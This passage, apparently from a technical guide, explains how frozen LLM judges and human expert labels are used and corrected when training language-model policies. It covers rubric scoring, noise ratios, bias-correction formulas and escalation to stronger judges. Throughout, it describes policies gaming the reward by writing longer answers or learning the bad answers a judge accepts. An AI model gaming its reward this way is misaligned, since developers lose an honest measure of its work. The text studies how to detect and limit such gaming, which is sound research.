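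In the trivia project, *Beyond Reasoning*, a frozen Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with a reference. After training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 34.1% of a set of real search questions correctly, up from 21.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 46.4%, up from 30.2%. The same judge graded these tests, so Yang and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's before and after training. Agreement rose from 89% to 95%, whereas it should have fallen if the policy had learned to exploit the judge's errors. This check is useful for any judge and easy to run, although marking short answers against a reference leaves a policy few errors to exploit.

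The other project had no such answer key. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Only the judge received a rubric and a reference solution, which another model had extracted from a published paper on the same problem. The judge had to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it, because it was otherwise too lenient. Plans over 750 words lost a point, which stopped the policy from raising its score by writing more.

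The researchers then recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare the plans the model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training. Three experts reviewed each pair of plans, and each expert spent up to 45 minutes on a pair.

| Question | Experts who preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
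| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is a more thorough investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

This is some of the best evidence that a frozen judge can train a better policy on open-ended work, because the evaluators were qualified people who had no part in the training. The improvement was modest, from an average of 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and the trained model's plans were harder to carry out.

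During training, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had already given the plans progressively lower scores on cost and effort, while the frozen judge's scores on the same criterion kept rising. The two judges' overall scores began to diverge around step 120, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. The experts therefore evaluated a policy selected using the stronger judge's scores, and nobody knows what they would have thought of a version from after the divergence.

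Smaller experiments in the same project, graded by Claude, suggest that this kind of early stop can replace the KL penalty. A 4-billion-parameter policy satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training against the 30-billion-parameter judge. After training, it satisfied 23.3% with the penalty and 29.7% without it. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty mostly works by ending progress early. But choosing the stopping point this way requires a better judge than the one used in training. Goel and colleagues point out that a company training the strongest model available has no such judge and would have to consult human experts throughout training.

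## Correcting a frozen judge with human labels

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred expert judgments are too few to train a good reward model, so a developer may do better to use them to correct a frozen judge. The experts' labels can show which prompt works best, how far the judge's scores are off on average, and where it is unreliable. Experts can also write comments that the developer uses to improve the prompt.

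### Choosing the prompt and rubric

The basic procedure is to have experts label a sample of the policy's responses, run several versions of the judge's prompt on the same sample, and keep the version that agrees most closely with the experts. Picking the best of many versions favours those that matched the experts partly by chance, so a fair estimate of the chosen version's accuracy requires new labels.

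The same kind of sample can help choose the judge. For *InsightPro* (2026), a project on generating research ideas, three experts scored 72 ideas without knowing which system produced each one. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of the weaker Qwen3.8-27B at 0.43.

An average like this can hide a criterion on which the judge is useless. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) measured two judges' agreement with experts on 320 summaries using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. For both judges, agreement was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency it was −0.42 for one and −0.11 for the other, worse than chance. The rubric may partly explain this, because it required text without formatting problems and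 every summary in the test set was in lowercase. If that is the cause, a developer could fix it by editing one line, but only after checking fluency separately.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested judges on 1,248 human-reviewed decisions about whether a cited source was relevant and supported the claim, and found that a cheaper model was good enough. But when the judges disagreed, their ranking changed and none reliably matched the human verdict. The findings come from a single, deliberately difficult document.

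The experts who set the standard for *Thomson* wrote training questions in their own fields, and only where they had a clear idea of the right answer. They also refined the rubrics, which split a general impression of quality into four to six criteria that the judge scores from 1 to 7. The developers combined the scores with a geometric mean so that one bad score counts heavily. For example, scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3. The rubrics cover the quality of the reasoning but not its correctness, which the judge can't reliably check without looking things up. Other rewards, which have access to the documents, cover correctness.

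### Comparing a judge's differences with its noise

Experts can't review a judge again after every change to its prompt, so the Thomson developers first ran a test that needs no human labels. It compares how much a judge's scores differ between responses with how much they differ when the judge scores the same response twice.

The developers took a fixed set of prompts with several responses each and had the judge score every response several times under identical settings. The variance between repeated scores of one response is noise, $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$. The variance between single scores of different responses to one prompt, $\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}$, contains that noise plus any stable differences. Subtracting the noise gives the **signal-to-noise ratio**:

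$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} - 1$$

Suppose single scores within a group have a variance of 1.5, and repeated scores of the same response have a variance of 1. The ratio is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.7, so the noise is larger than the real differences. A judge that scores at random has a ratio of about 0, however widely its scores are spread. The tie rate in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* can't be used to detect such a judge, because random scores on a fine scale rarely tie.

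The developers used the ratio to reject unsuitable combinations of judge model, prompt, reasoning effort and number of criteria per call. They found that it predicted whether a reward would go up during training, but a reward can go up while the work gets worse. For example, a judge that scored summaries only by length would have an excellent ratio. The developers therefore use the ratio only as a filter and leave the final decision to experts.

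Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, apply the same idea to each rubric criterion during training. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, checks every response five times on each criterion. If $\varphi$ is the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same response, the share of the variance in an average of $K$ verdicts that comes from stable differences between responses is

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\varphi}{1 + (K-1)\varphi}$$

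When $\varphi$ is 0.2, real differences account for 20% of the variance in single verdicts and 56% of the variance in averages of five verdicts. The method drops a criterion for the whole response group when this share is probably below half.

More than 40% of the rubric signals on HealthBench were unstable. Dropping the unreliable ones raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score from 46.2 to 49.7 and a 30-billion-parameter policy's from 69.7 to 74.3. The comparison is fair because the baseline also averaged repeated verdicts. When Yin and colleagues made the judge always choose its most likely answer, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

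### Subtracting the judge's bias

Another option is to accept that the judge is biased and measure by how much. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) takes this approach instead of trying to build a better judge. Prediction-powered inference combines many judge verdicts with a small sample that both the judge and people have labeled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for yes-or-no verdicts:

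$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of responses the judge approves in the large sample. For each of the $m$ responses in the small sample, $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict and $Y_j$ is the human one.

Suppose a judge approves 70% of 10,000 summaries. People and the judge both check another 200 from the same source, with these results:

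| | People approve | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 112 | 28 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 52 |

The judge approves 140 of the 200 and people approve 120, so the judge's approval rate is 10 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 70% − 10% = 60%.

The 200 human labels alone would also have given an estimate of 60%, but with a standard error of 3.5 points. Using them to correct the judge's 10,000 verdicts lowers the standard error to about 3.0 points, as if people had labeled about 275 summaries. That is a modest gain, and it depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Here they disagree on 18% of summaries. If they disagreed on more than about 25%, with the same average bias, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human labels alone.

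A refinement solves this by giving the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), with large samples the refined estimate is never less precise than an estimate from human labels alone. With very few labels, the correction can still do worse than ignoring the judge, so the paper's software requires at least 15 labeled items.

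Correcting a judge's average score with human labels helps decide whether one policy is better than another. It can't improve the reward in training that compares responses within a group, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves their differences unchanged.

### Correcting the training labels

Training needs a correction that can vary from pair to pair. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build one into the DPO loss:

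$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{judge}}^{\text{large}} - \left(L_{\text{judge}}^{\text{small}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{small}}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on a large set of pairs labeled by the judge. The bracket measures how much the loss changes on a small set of pairs, labeled by both people and the judge, when the judge's labels replace the human ones.

In the earlier case, people prefer the shorter answer 60% of the time and the judge only 40%. The corrected loss treats the shorter answer as winning 0.40 − (0.40 − 0.60) = 60% of the time, which matches the human rate. Adding 200 human labels to 10,000 from the judge without this correction would move the figure only from 40% to 40.4%.

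The two sets of responses may come from different models, so Xia and colleagues give more weight to human-labeled pairs that the model that produced the large set would be more likely to write. Ackermann and colleagues do the same when they update a reward model.

Xia and colleagues prove that their methods can recover human preferences from mixed labels under three conditions. The prompts in both sets must come from the same distribution. The weights must be known or possible to estimate well, and this condition fails if the large set contains kinds of response that the small set's model almost never generates. The human labels must also reflect the preferences the developer wants, since the method treats them as the truth. The strongest result, that one of their estimators is as precise as the data allow, applies only to evaluating a policy fixed in advance, not to training one.

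In experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the corrected methods performed nearly as well as training on clean labels for every pair. The experiments used models to simulate some of the human labels.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

The system that Xu and colleagues built to call a frozen judge only when a reward model is uncertain works as follows:

1. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learns from 6,766 human preference pairs. It reads two responses together and predicts the difference between their rewards.
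2. A special output layer also measures how far each new pair is from the training data.
3. The policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the reward model compares every pair.
4. If a pair is too unfamiliar, the system sends it to DeepSeek-R1, whose verdict replaces the reward model's prediction.
5. Each response's advantage is its average reward difference from the other three. A response that is ahead by 1.0 and 0.5 and behind by 0.3 has an advantage of 0.4.

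The system measures unfamiliarity rather than uncertainty in general because a pair can also be uncertain when people disagree about it, and a stronger judge can't resolve that disagreement.

The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks when the system sent different pairs to the judge.

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 68.0% |
| The most unfamiliar 42–44% | 91.6% | 81.9% |
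| The same number at random | 89.1% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 88.1% |

Unfamiliar pairs also take the judge longer, so counting calls slightly overstates the benefit. In about 540 seconds on RewardBench, the system could send the judge either the most unfamiliar 24% of pairs or a random 42%. Accuracy was 90.6% for the unfamiliar pairs and 89.1% for the random ones.

The effect on trained policies was small. On Arena-Hard, which a language model grades, the policy scored 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when the system sent the judge 18% of pairs, chosen for their unfamiliarity, and 28.5% when it sent about as many chosen at random.

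Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain cases to people, but did not test this. A developer with a frozen judge and no reward model could look for cases where several judges disagree, or where one judge changes its verdict when the order of the responses is swapped. These checks miss errors that judges share, such as accepting that 20 shirts take 16 hours to dry.

Labels collected this way are also unsuitable for estimating the judge's average bias. Suppose the judge is 30 points too generous on the most uncertain tenth of responses and 5 points too generous on the rest. Its average bias is 7.5 points, but a developer who labels only that tenth will subtract 30. Some of the human labels therefore have to come from a random sample.

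### Using experts' comments

Unlike a score alone, a written comment can explain to a judge why a response is good or bad. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much training improves when the judge keeps receiving such comments. They used a stronger language model as the "expert" instead of a person. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for AI safety experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In the other, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. The judge was the same model as the starting policy.

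In the version that left the judge's weights alone, each round had these steps:

1. The expert comments on and scores new responses from the policy.
2. A strong model reads ten of these critiques next to the judge's own and writes a rubric to bring the judge closer to the expert. It does this 10 or 20 times, using different critiques.
3. The three rubrics that agree best with the expert on several hundred other responses become the judge's prompts, and the judge's scores under them become the reward.
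4. After every 50 training steps, the expert scores about 100 responses. Training continues unless the expert's scores have dropped, in which case a new round begins.

Ye and Benton measured results against a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scored responses. They counted that policy's improvement over the starting model as 100%.

| Judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
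|---|---|---|
| Frozen, original prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Frozen, rubrics from comments | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on comments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The 30-fold saving therefore came with only about a third of the possible improvement, and the judge did just as well with its original prompt. The 10-fold saving came with the full improvement but required fine-tuning the judge. Comments did help a frozen judge on the stories, where the original prompt worked badly. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models need less guidance on how to score.

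Even training with the original-prompt judge relied on the expert's scores to decide when to stop. In the rubric version, most of the expert samples went to choosing prompts and checking for over-optimization, and very few to the comments inside the rubrics. The story experiment used about 3,000 expert samples. A human expert who spent 15 minutes on each would need 750 hours.

Comments mattered more for fine-tuned judges. A judge trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimization within 200 steps of every update, while one trained on comments without scores did as well as one trained on both. Asking the expert to comment on the responses with the most variable judge scores, or the largest disagreement between judge and expert, worked no better than picking responses at random.

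These results come from two tasks with one or two runs per method. Human experts may also be less consistent with each other than a single model is with itself.

### When an early correction stops working

All of these corrections depend on the responses that people or experts saw. In the earlier example, a quirk makes the judge score 1% of summaries 0.5 too high, so its average bias is 0.005. A sample of 200 summaries has about a 13% chance of including none of the overscored ones. Once training has raised their share to 60%, the average bias is 0.30, and subtracting the original 0.005 removes almost none of it. Liu, Shi and Sun make the same point about reward models, whose accuracy on the original responses doesn't guarantee accuracy on those that an optimized policy writes.

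*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a corrected estimator that remains unbiased when the responses change, under an assumption about the judge. Corrections of this kind usually assume that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the judge always accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 5% of good ones, for example, a developer can correct for those errors whatever the mix of good and bad answers. That assumption is reasonable for comparing unrelated models, but a policy trained against the judge can learn to write the kinds of bad answers the judge accepts, which raises the 20% rate.

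Ye and Benton found direct evidence of the problem with their fine-tuned judges. They kept the judge from each round of the story experiment and trained new policies from scratch against it. The judges agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the starting model's, but after several hundred steps, the judges from later rounds agreed with the expert more. Policies trained against the second or third judge achieved the full improvement, but the policy trained against the first judge, which had learned only from the starting model's stories, did not.

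Updating a frozen judge's prompt partway through training was less successful. After the first 350 steps, new rubrics generally didn't restore agreement to its original level, and later rounds added little. Ye and Benton also found over-optimization hard to reverse, so fresh expert labels are most useful before the policy starts to get worse.
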